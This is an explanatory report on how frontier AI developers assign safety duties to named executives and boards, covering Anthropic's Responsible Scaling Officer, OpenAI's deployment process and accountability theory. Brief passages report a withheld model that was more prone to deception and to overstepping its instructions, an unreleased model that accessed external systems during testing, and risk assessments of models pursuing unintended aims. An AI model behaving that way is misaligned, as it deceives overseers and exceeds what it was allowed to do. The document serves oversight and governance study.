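# Named safety executives and board oversight duties at frontier AI developers

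## Who decides at an AI company, and what it means to hold them accountable

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Laws identify these companies by the computing power they use for training and, for heavier duties, also by their revenue. Since 2023, they have written their own rules on catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Some have also named people and committees to apply the rules. The value of these arrangements depends on who in the company actually decides and what duties that person owes to others.

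### Officers, directors and safety frameworks

Officers, such as the chief executive (CEO), run a company from day to day. Directors sit on its board, which appoints the CEO, can dismiss them, and oversees the business as a whole. Because a board meets only occasionally, it often assigns a subject such as audit or safety to a board committee, a small group of directors who examine it more closely and report back.

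Officers and directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of people who manage what belongs to others. They must act with care and in good faith, and they may not put their own interests first. They do not owe this duty to a hospital that loses its patient records in an AI-driven break-in, though the hospital might have claims under other law. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The directors largely decide for themselves how to balance the two.

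A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk before and after it trains, uses or releases a model. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and some form of internal and external oversight. The companies don't all define catastrophe the same way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and Anthropic covers the legal definitions in separate documents.

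A named safety executive is someone the company identifies, by office or by name, as responsible for carrying out the framework. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), whom Anthropic describes as a designated member of staff. The word "officer" in a job title does not make someone an officer in company law, with the fiduciary duties that follow.

### From test result to release

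In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This was a deployment decision, a choice about whether to put a model into use, either for the public (external deployment) or among the company's own staff and systems (internal deployment). OpenAI published the steps for making such decisions in an appendix to the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Those steps may change, because by August 2026 the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

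The process starts with testers, who can't let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it can. Instead, they score it on proxy tasks and compare the score with a level they fixed beforehand. A high score means the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Models often do better later, when users find better tools or prompts for them, so OpenAI treats a single test result as a lower bound. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

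OpenAI uses two thresholds. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and it requires sufficient safeguards before deployment. "Critical" means that a model poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and it requires safeguards during development too. In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. It had concluded that Astra, suitably equipped, could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. The testers who establish this cannot halt a release, but their finding changes what the company must do under its own rules before it can go ahead.

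The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones. Its role is advisory, and OpenAI states that company leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

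The CEO or the CEO's designate then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so much of what the committee knows about a launch comes from the people whose decision it reviews.

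On paper, two parties can stop a release at OpenAI: the CEO (or designate) and the board. It is harder to tell who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explained that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more inclined to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task. Both accounts attribute the decision to "OpenAI". Jackson credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

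Anthropic's process requires more approvals. It centers on the Risk Report, in which the company assesses its models' dangers and explains whether the benefits justify them. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weak points. The CEO and the RSO then review and approve it, and they have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans. The procedure has no rule for a disagreement between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the directors, receive the report after it is approved. They get a vote beforehand only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other developers' models make the danger unavoidable anyway. Risk Reports appear only every three to six months, so a launch may well fall between two of them, which is when the RSO's separate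 duty to approve relevant deployment decisions matters most.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that the delay would last six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Press accounts differ on what was delayed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it was training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, which fits the passage that CyberScoop quoted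 from Amodei.

The limit on staff use may be the more important one, because a model can do damage before any customer has it. eWeek reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and that the company then paused its largest planned training run of one type. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, accordingly sets out safeguards for research and internal deployment as well as for release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the review that comes before internal deployment. The public usually learns of decisions about internal use late, if at all. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has publicly analysed.

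### Duties before, blame after

People use "accountable" to mean two different things. The first is a duty, set before any harm occurs, to take stated steps to prevent it, such as running a test, reading a report, or withholding approval if the safeguards fall short. The second is blame, a judgement after the event about whose fault it was.

A Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) who approves a launch without reading the risk assessment has failed in a duty, even if the model never hurts anyone. An RSO can also fulfill that duty by reading everything, asking the right questions and approving in good faith, and the model may still do great harm. An outsider can check whether the RSO fulfilled the duty before any harm occurs. Anthropic commits to roughly this sort of check about once a year, when a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting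 decisions were good.

A forward-looking duty is only as firm as the text that contains it, though. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The CEO and the RSO, two of the people with the most duties under the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Some of the contents are deliberately soft. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets against which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Under a voluntary framework, whether they do so depends mostly on their willingness.

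### Just culture, and who it leaves out

People who study accidents are generally wary of blame because crews that expect punishment keep quiet about near misses. Investigators learn a great deal from these incidents, which often only the crew saw. In 1976 the US aviation regulator and NASA opened a confidential reporting system to encourage crews to come forward. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a penalty.

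The usual definition of a just culture comes from the psychologist James Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). In such a culture, people trust that they can report their mistakes, and they also know which conduct is acceptable and which is not. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, brought the idea to hospitals in a 2001 primer for health care executives. Under his scheme, a manager consoles a nurse who makes a slip, coaches one who has drifted into a risky shortcut, and punishes only one who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk.

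This bargain is sensible for pilots and nurses, who work with equipment, staffing and procedures that other people chose, and who know things those people need to hear. It is much less useful when applied to the people who made those choices. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, objected in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line matters more than where it runs. In most organisations, managers draw it for everyone below them. Anthropic has one safeguard against this, which requires that at least one director receive any staff report about the RSO's conduct.

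Modern accident analysis widens the gap. Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with accidents happening when the holes line up. An investigator who thinks this way looks beyond the nurse's actions to the rota, the software and the budget. This nearly always explains an accident better than "the nurse was careless". But suppose a model does serious harm after release. The testers were short of time, the advisory group relied on the testers, the CEO relied on the advisory group, and the board saw a summary. Each acted reasonably on what the last one handed over. The investigation correctly recommends longer tests and clearer summaries, but nobody at the top has to answer for anything in particular. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980.

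In the AI industry, the marginal-risk argument spreads responsibility beyond the company to its competitors, even before anything has gone wrong. The argument has some merit. If a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, the world may well end up less safe, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for no longer promising to meet its full safety recommendations unilaterally. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have put conditions on using the argument. Anthropic requires extra votes by the board and the trust, while OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards and must keep them stronger than the other developer's.

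OpenAI commits to finding the root cause, scope and impact of an incident, making longer-term fixes, and reporting to the authorities where the law requires it. This is decent accident analysis, but the published outline has no step for the people the incident hurt and gives no named person an obligation to them.

### Dekker's three questions

Dekker's alternative borrows from restorative justice, a movement in criminal law that puts repairing harm ahead of punishment. Under restorative accountability, people responding to an accident first ask who is hurt, what they need and whose obligation it is to meet that need. The usual questions are which rule someone broke, how bad the breach was and what the penalty should be.

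A hospital case illustrates the difference. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, took a paralysing agent instead of a sedative from an electronic medicine cabinet, and the patient died. Vaught reported the error at once. The hospital dismissed her, and the state prosecuted her but no executives. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. The usual questions had clear answers, because Vaught had overridden the cabinet's safeguards and missed several warnings. Dekker's questions are about who was hurt, what they needed, and who could provide it. The patient's family was hurt, and so was Vaught, in a different way. The family needed a truthful account and some reason to believe that the next patient would be safer. Vaught could give part of that account, but only the hospital's management could give the rest and change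 how the cabinets worked. By Vaught's account, nurses were routinely overriding them at the time. The hospital had instead settled with the family on confidential terms and had not reported the medication error to regulators, who heard of it through an anonymous tip.

In that case, the obligation belonged to the people who had the power to meet it, and neither the trial nor the search for a root cause was designed to identify them. An AI company's leaders have that kind of power over a deployment decision. What could bind them before anyone knows whether a model will do harm? If it does, what would they owe, and to whom?

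## Arguments for and against personal safety duties

Giving a named person a specific safety job in writing, and holding that person to it, is one way to bind a company's leaders before anyone knows whether a model will do harm. The idea has backers inside the industry. Tsetis (2026), an investor in Anthropic and xAI, argues in *Giorgos Tsetis* that AI executives should face personal legal consequences, because responsibility that stops at the company is only "an expense". Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on a Senate bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

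The case for personal duties starts from the difficulty of working out who is responsible for what a large organisation does, and it doesn't depend on wanting to punish anyone.

### The problem of many hands

People usually respond to the problem of many hands by blaming whoever is in charge, or the institution as a whole. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, explains why neither works. Blaming only individuals may mean blaming people who could not have prevented the harm, or letting a leader "take responsibility" without consequences. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

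One of Thompson's cases is the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers. Managers had approved pipes that were riskier than their company's standards allowed. Halliburton, a contractor, had used a cementing procedure with known flaws, and the rig's operator had skipped a certification. When the rig exploded, the workers on it did not know who was in charge. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that machine learning has the same difficulty, because no single person makes all the development decisions and each group of engineers builds on software from elsewhere.

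On the standard view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Organisations supply excuses on every count. A common one is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is also the marginal-risk argument when a whole company uses it. Thompson's reply is that if the excuse works for one person it works for each of the others in turn, and then nobody is responsible. (Marginal risk may still justify a policy, but it doesn't settle who answers for the policy's results.)

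*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) calls it "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in such cases. Thompson partly agrees, arguing that investigators could identify many more responsible people than they usually do, especially if they ask about a specific failure, such as a skipped precaution, instead of the whole disaster. But even after they have blamed everyone who deserves it, the individual faults will often look small beside the damage.

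### Changing the question

Thompson's way out is to appoint overseers in advance. If they neglect their task, "we will know whom to blame", even when the disaster itself is the work of many hands. Applied to a model launch, the argument runs like this:

1. Before the launch, the company writes down what one office must do, such as reading the full test report and refusing approval if a safeguard misses its target.
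2. One person accepts the office, along with the information and authority that the job needs.
3. Whether that person did the job is now a question about one person's conduct. An auditor can answer it from records, even if nobody ever works out what caused the harm.
4. Most of the usual excuses then fail. The person knew the duty and had the power to carry it out. It doesn't help to say that a colleague would have approved the launch anyway, because the duty was not the colleague's.

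Personal safety duties replace the question of who caused a harm with the question of whether an executive did what the office required. The second question is easier to answer, partly because it is narrower. An executive who doesn't read a test report may make no difference to the outcome, if the report was reassuring and wrong. That failure justifies a penalty for not reading the report, and perhaps nothing more, so it can't make one person answerable for a whole catastrophe.

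The argument also depends heavily on its second step. Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but concedes that these goals conflict because people learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. Thompson also thinks the duty requires a new office with its own mandate, not just an addition to an existing officer's job description. A CEO who doubles as the safety lead would not meet that standard.

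Naming someone in advance is one of several ways to single out an individual. *Varieties of Responsibility and Organizational Crime* (Braithwaite and Fisse, 1985), which drew on interviews with 30 executives at six large Japanese companies, calls this method "nominated accountability". In other cases, the head of the company took responsibility regardless of who was at fault, the senior person on the spot did, or the company looked for the most culpable person afterwards. A chief executive's resignation is quick and visible, but it reveals little about who ignored which warning. Searching for the most culpable person brings back the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed that it is hard to single one out.

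### One launch under three arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a developer's safety framework allows its filter against hacking requests to miss up to 1% of disguised requests in testing. On Monday the testers report that it misses 5%. The company launches the model on Thursday anyway. Two months later a gang uses the model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital cancels operations for a week.

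If the company has not named a safety executive, an investigator may find that the testers ran the tests, the product manager assumed that the safety team was satisfied, and the CEO saw a summary that described the filter as "close to target". Each of them can plausibly claim to have behaved sensibly. The hospital can try to sue the company, but nobody there had agreed to read the 5% figure and act on it.

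Now suppose the company has a head of safety who reviews test results and advises the CEO but cannot stop a launch. The investigator can ask whether this person read the report and gave the CEO a clear written warning before Thursday. If so, the only person with a safety duty fulfilled it, even though the model was released with a filter five times worse than the framework allows. The investigator then turns to the CEO, who can say that the warning was one consideration among several, since no document required the CEO to do more than listen.

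If the head of safety has a veto and written duties, an investigator can ask more specific questions. The duties might be to read the full report, to withhold approval if the filter's result is above 1% unless there are written reasons for an exception, and to tell the board if anyone launches without approval. The investigator can then ask whether the head of safety approved the launch and on what grounds, or, if not, who overrode the veto. The investigator can also ask the CEO whether the head of safety had enough time and staff, and the directors what they did after they were notified. But everyone may have done what their office required. If the filter had passed at 0.8% and the gang had still found a way through, the hospital would still have lost its week, but there would be no breach to punish.

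Few developers have named a safety officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and found it unclear whether the RSO is one of the decision-makers or one of the people who independently check their decisions.

### Responsibility without power

An executive who can only advise is in much the same position as a chief compliance officer at a financial firm, whose job is to see that the firm obeys securities law. These officers have complained for years about becoming scapegoats. The New York City Bar Association's *Framework for Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2023) objects that the system makes them personally responsible for conduct that other people determine, without guaranteeing them minimum resources. Corporate Compliance Insights describes an order in which a regulator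 called one such officer "responsible" for administering a compliance programme but did not state that the officer had authority over the advisers whose conduct was at issue. Companies can also plan in advance for an executive to take the blame. For a 1984 book on the drug industry, the criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed two American executives whose job title was "vice-president responsible for going to jail".

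The bar association proposes charging officers only for "wholesale failure", which roughly means a lasting neglect of a central and clearly specified duty, with no good-faith effort to meet it. A lack of resources would count in the officer's favour. The proposal's leniency is unsurprising, since the committee behind it worked with financial industry associations, but it is right that nobody should be held responsible for more than they had the power to do.

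That protects the officer but leaves a gap in accountability above them. Braithwaite (2022), in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, addresses this with the legal scholar Brent Fisse's principle that everyone responsible should be held to account, including executives, the board and the company itself. In the hospital case, the CEO would also need a written duty, such as answering any safety warning in writing before launch.

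Personal liability may also give some power to the person who bears it. Security Magazine's *36% of organizations have outlined roles within cybersecurity teams* covers a survey by the cloud company Fastly in which 93% of organisations had changed their policies over worries about the personal liability of security chiefs, and 41% had given them a larger role in board-level decisions. In survey results from Security Magazine, 41% of respondents said personal liability had made boards take security more seriously, but only 10% said the extra support had led to a bigger budget.

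### Bad news and paperwork

The New York City Bar Association's *Report on Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2020) warns that liability judged in hindsight can discourage officers from doing their job properly and isolate them from the rest of the business. If colleagues think the safety executive is building a legal defence, they will be careful what they put in an email. Tsetis instead expects executives with something to lose to make sure that problems reach them early, before anyone plays them down.

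Which effect is stronger probably depends on what triggers the penalty. Tsetis would punish leaders who know of serious risks and release the product anyway, ignore warnings or hide problems. A rule that punishes executives only for risks they knew about gives them a reason to avoid finding out, which a duty to investigate would remove. Thompson likewise accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose two further protections in *Who Can Say No?*. First, a review should judge a decision by the evidence available at the time, not its outcome, because otherwise executives will behave like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Second, the names of staff who object should go to an outside supervisor, not into the public record.

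These duties produce documents, which are easy to mistake for safety. In *Are cybersecurity chiefs focusing too much on legal liability* (Vasquez, 2025), Fastly's security chief, Marshall Erwin, says that assigning blame takes time and resources away from defending systems. Braithwaite describes consultants in Australian care homes who arrived with checklists and then ran careless surveys to show that residents had noticed an improvement.

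Rosenbacke and colleagues propose looking at results that are harder to fake: whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop a launch, and how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. This helps, but the reply to the paperwork objection is still weaker than the replies to the others. An auditor can only check a duty that is written down precisely, and the more precise it is, the easier it is to satisfy without thinking. An auditor can check whether an executive read the test report, but not whether they worried about what the tests left out, which is what the duty is meant to achieve.

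### Who would take the job?

Personal duties may lead able people to refuse the job. The bar association's 2020 report raises the concern that liability will reduce the number of compliance officers. Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* cites a 2026 survey in which 78% of security chiefs were concerned about their own liability, up from 56% a year earlier. But in Security Magazine's results, only 15% of respondents thought the prospect of prosecution would deter candidates, while 49% thought it would increase accountability. These are opinions, mostly from vendors' surveys, and they don't measure how many people actually turn down jobs. Some refusals would also be useful, because a candidate who rejects the post for its lack of a veto alerts the company to an important limit on the post's authority.

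Companies can reassure safety executives by promising to cover their losses. According to Help Net Security's *How CISOs are balancing risk, pressure and board expectations*, roughly two-thirds of security chiefs say their organisations protect them if a breach has legal or financial consequences. An indemnity (the company's promise to pay) or an insurance policy can make the job bearable for someone who acts in good faith, but it can also remove the reason to be careful. The obvious compromise is to cover legal costs and honest mistakes but not a knowing breach of duty. Dismissal and a ban from similar posts are harder to insure against.

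### The price of an early release

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these details. In this example, releasing a model before its safeguards are ready earns the company an extra $300 million and the responsible executive a $2 million bonus. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

| Invented case | Gain | Penalty | Chance of paying | Expected penalty |
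|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays a fine | $300 million | $10 million | 10% | $1 million |
| Executive returns the bonus | $2 million | $2 million | 10% | $0.2 million |
| Executive returns several years' pay | $2 million | $30 million | 10% | $3 million |
| Executive returns less, but detection is better | $2 million | $5 million | 60% | $3 million |

The company comes out $299 million ahead. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $3 billion to cancel the gain. The executive who risks only the $2 million bonus also comes out ahead unless detection is certain, since even a 90% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $1.8 million. In this example, clawback (taking back pay already awarded) deters the executive only if it takes back more than the bonus.

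With better detection, a much smaller penalty can deter equally well. This is the strongest practical argument for setting duties in advance, since an auditor can discover an unread test report without waiting for a disaster such as a hospital losing its network. The argument also fits Braithwaite's reading of the research on corporate crime. He finds little evidence that deterrent punishment works by itself and much stronger evidence for detection followed by a mixture of responses.

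This deterrent is easily weakened, though. If an insurer covers 90% of the $30 million, the expected penalty falls to $0.3 million and early release is again profitable for the executive. The company could also offset the penalty by raising the bonus to $4 million, a small part of its $299 million. A penalty on the executive therefore needs to be paired with a serious penalty on the company. These calculations leave out lawsuits, lost customers and conscience, any of which could outweigh the fine.

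### Evidence that would favour each side

If personal duties work, named executives should sometimes delay or change a launch before anything has gone wrong, and companies should sometimes discipline them for breaches that hurt nobody. Reports of near misses should rise, at least at first, after the duties begin, because executives will start asking for them. The critics' case would be stronger if those reports stopped or began to read as though lawyers had written them, if every review ended in approval, or if safety heads lost their jobs after accidents while the CEOs who overruled them stayed. Short tenures and long vacancies in these posts would also support it.

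Some of these signs are ambiguous. Many vetoes could mean that the executive is vigilant or that the company keeps building unsafe models. OpenAI stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra without publicly identifying who decided, which is mild evidence that a public name isn't always necessary. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew whether anyone inside the company had a written duty to stop the launch.

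## Named safety officers in company frameworks

Among the large developers, Anthropic comes closest to giving one person a written duty to stop an unsafe launch. Its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a post created in the first version of the company's policy in 2023, approves certain decisions about training and releasing models. OpenAI divides similar work between an advisory group and a head of preparedness, a job that nobody has kept for long. Most other developers name a committee or refer only to senior leadership.

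### The RSO's six duties

The version in force in mid-November 2026 was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Under it, the RSO must:

1. propose updates to the policy when it needs them;
2. approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
3. review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
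4. oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources;
5. receive and deal with reports of possible breaches;
6. make judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies.

The second duty matters most, because a decision that needs the RSO's approval shouldn't go ahead without it. But it covers only "relevant" decisions, and the sixth duty lets the RSO judge what that word means, so in practice the RSO has a large say in which decisions need their approval. The RSO also proposes changes to the rules and handles complaints about breaches of them. A conscientious officer could do a lot of good with this much discretion, but one under pressure could let almost anything through without breaking a rule.

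The fourth duty is also vague because Anthropic doesn't attach a budget or headcount to "sufficient resources". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that the company could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. An RSO could then cite that commitment in a budget dispute.

The policy has no rules on who appoints the RSO, how long the appointment lasts, whom the RSO reports to or who can remove the RSO. Presumably the CEO can remove the RSO, as with most staff. If so, this weakens the requirement that both approve a Risk Report, because the CEO could replace an RSO who withheld approval.

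The first RSO was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, when the company was also recruiting a head of responsible scaling to work on the policy. A co-founder is much harder to sideline than a hired compliance officer. But McCandlish and Kaplan each had another senior job and a large stake in the company's growth, so the arrangement falls short of Thompson's recommendation that overseers have a separate office with its own mandate.

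### What the RSO signs

The conclusions in Anthropic's Risk Reports are matters of degree. More than 60 pages of the August 2026 report cover the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that the models covered are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not detected. If they do, it considers its other defences "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The RSO has to decide whether those two judgements together are good enough. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review this part of the assessment.

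The CEO and RSO receive the draft along with criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. Anthropic requires them to include the internal criticism when they send an approved report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors can therefore see what staff objected to, but normally only after the decision.

Full external reviews also come late. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the trust consider the report. For now, a review is mandatory only if the report covers a model above the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review.

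If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on the marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison mattered, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a "major role", the board and the trust must both approve the report.

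The difference between "partly" and "major" could decide who has the final say. If a report concludes that a model's safeguards against bioweapons work well, the CEO and RSO can approve it themselves. If it concludes that the safeguards are poor but that a rival's model already offers the same help with bioweapons, the board and the trust clearly have to vote. A more likely report would say that the safeguards probably work, and that the rival's model limits the damage if they don't. Someone then has to decide how much the case depends on the rival's model, and the RSO is responsible for interpreting the policy.

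Anthropic requires each Risk Report to discuss any decisions since the last report to use a significantly riskier model inside the company, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. This is a good idea, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may have approved those decisions, also approves the report.

As another check, at least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the complete report, so they can notice if the public version is misleading. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to receive it. Anthropic said that some information is too sensitive to share that widely as the company grows. That seems fair, but it leaves fewer people able to object.

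### Reporting a breach

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously or by name. The company must offer a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. It promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds, take proportionate action if the report is correct, and protect the employee from retaliation.

The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly, and it "may" tell the public. A director must receive any complaint about the RSO, which stops the RSO from suppressing it, but the policy doesn't specify who then investigates. The policy also doesn't require the company to tell the trust.

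Anthropic expanded the reporting channels in February and gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). This helps because many people who notice a problem aren't sure whether it is a violation. But the procedure covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, pointed out that the earlier version was not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic said it dealt with other misconduct under unpublished policies.

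The same log includes examples of breaches. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Others were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case. It responded partly by tracking compliance better and partly by loosening the rules, for example by extending the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six.

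A longer interval may well have produced better tests, as Anthropic argued. But when the same office enforces a rule and proposes changes to it, changing the rule will often be the easiest way to deal with a breach. The board has to approve any change, so directors could start assessing how the policy is working by asking which amendments followed a missed requirement.

### What version 3.0 changed

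Until February 2026, the RSO had something closer to a checklist. Under the version of its policy that Anthropic used in 2025, a model could go ahead if its abilities were still far enough below the next capability threshold. If they had passed it, the company had to have the required safeguards in place and reassess the model. If it couldn't install them immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level some other way until it could. Anthropic had also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

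Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, removed that commitment. It also turned some of the stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these was security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, roughly what the research institute RAND calls Security Level 4. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

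Most of the stronger promises now depend on what other companies do. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model above the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until there is a strong argument that the model's catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot match their safety. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

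Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. As a second reason, Williams and Freund say the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to pay for very expensive safeguards or even stop.

Some evidence supports the second reason. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automating AI research. It added that this was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. A company in that position has to make a close judgment when one answer is much more burdensome than the other. Anthropic sensibly chose to write a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, but a less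 careful company might have relied on the finding and skipped the report.

Williams and Freund were initially negative about version 3.0, mainly because it makes the release of a dangerously risky model more likely. They also thought competitors might copy the weaker promises without copying the new reports. They argued that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They became more positive after looking at the details. A footnote to the old pause commitment let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They doubted that the company would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

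Other critics have been less forgiving. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, describe a public statement about the severe risks of Anthropic's work, which gathered more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Nobel laureates. It appeared the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in November. (The Center for AI Safety, which publishes their newsletter, led the statement.)

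Williams and Freund are probably right that an honest policy is better than a dishonest one, but the new policy makes it harder to hold the RSO to account. Under the old version, an outsider with access to the records could check whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the required safeguards were in place. Now the outsider has to judge whether the RSO was reasonable in thinking that the benefits justified the risks. Two careful people could easily disagree about that, and an RSO who got it badly wrong could nearly always offer some defence. If Anthropic required its board to approve any model above a certain level of capability, as Williams and Freund suggest it could, that would restore at least one rule that anyone can check.

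### A threshold crossed in a share prospectus

In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had reached the automated research threshold. The company reaches this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, automated research plausibly contributed a lot to the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

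Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold improvement (nine times nine) in a single year. This is a demanding standard, and it differs from doubling researchers' productivity.

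In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. If a year of progress would normally bring a ninefold improvement, that speed-up would make it 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

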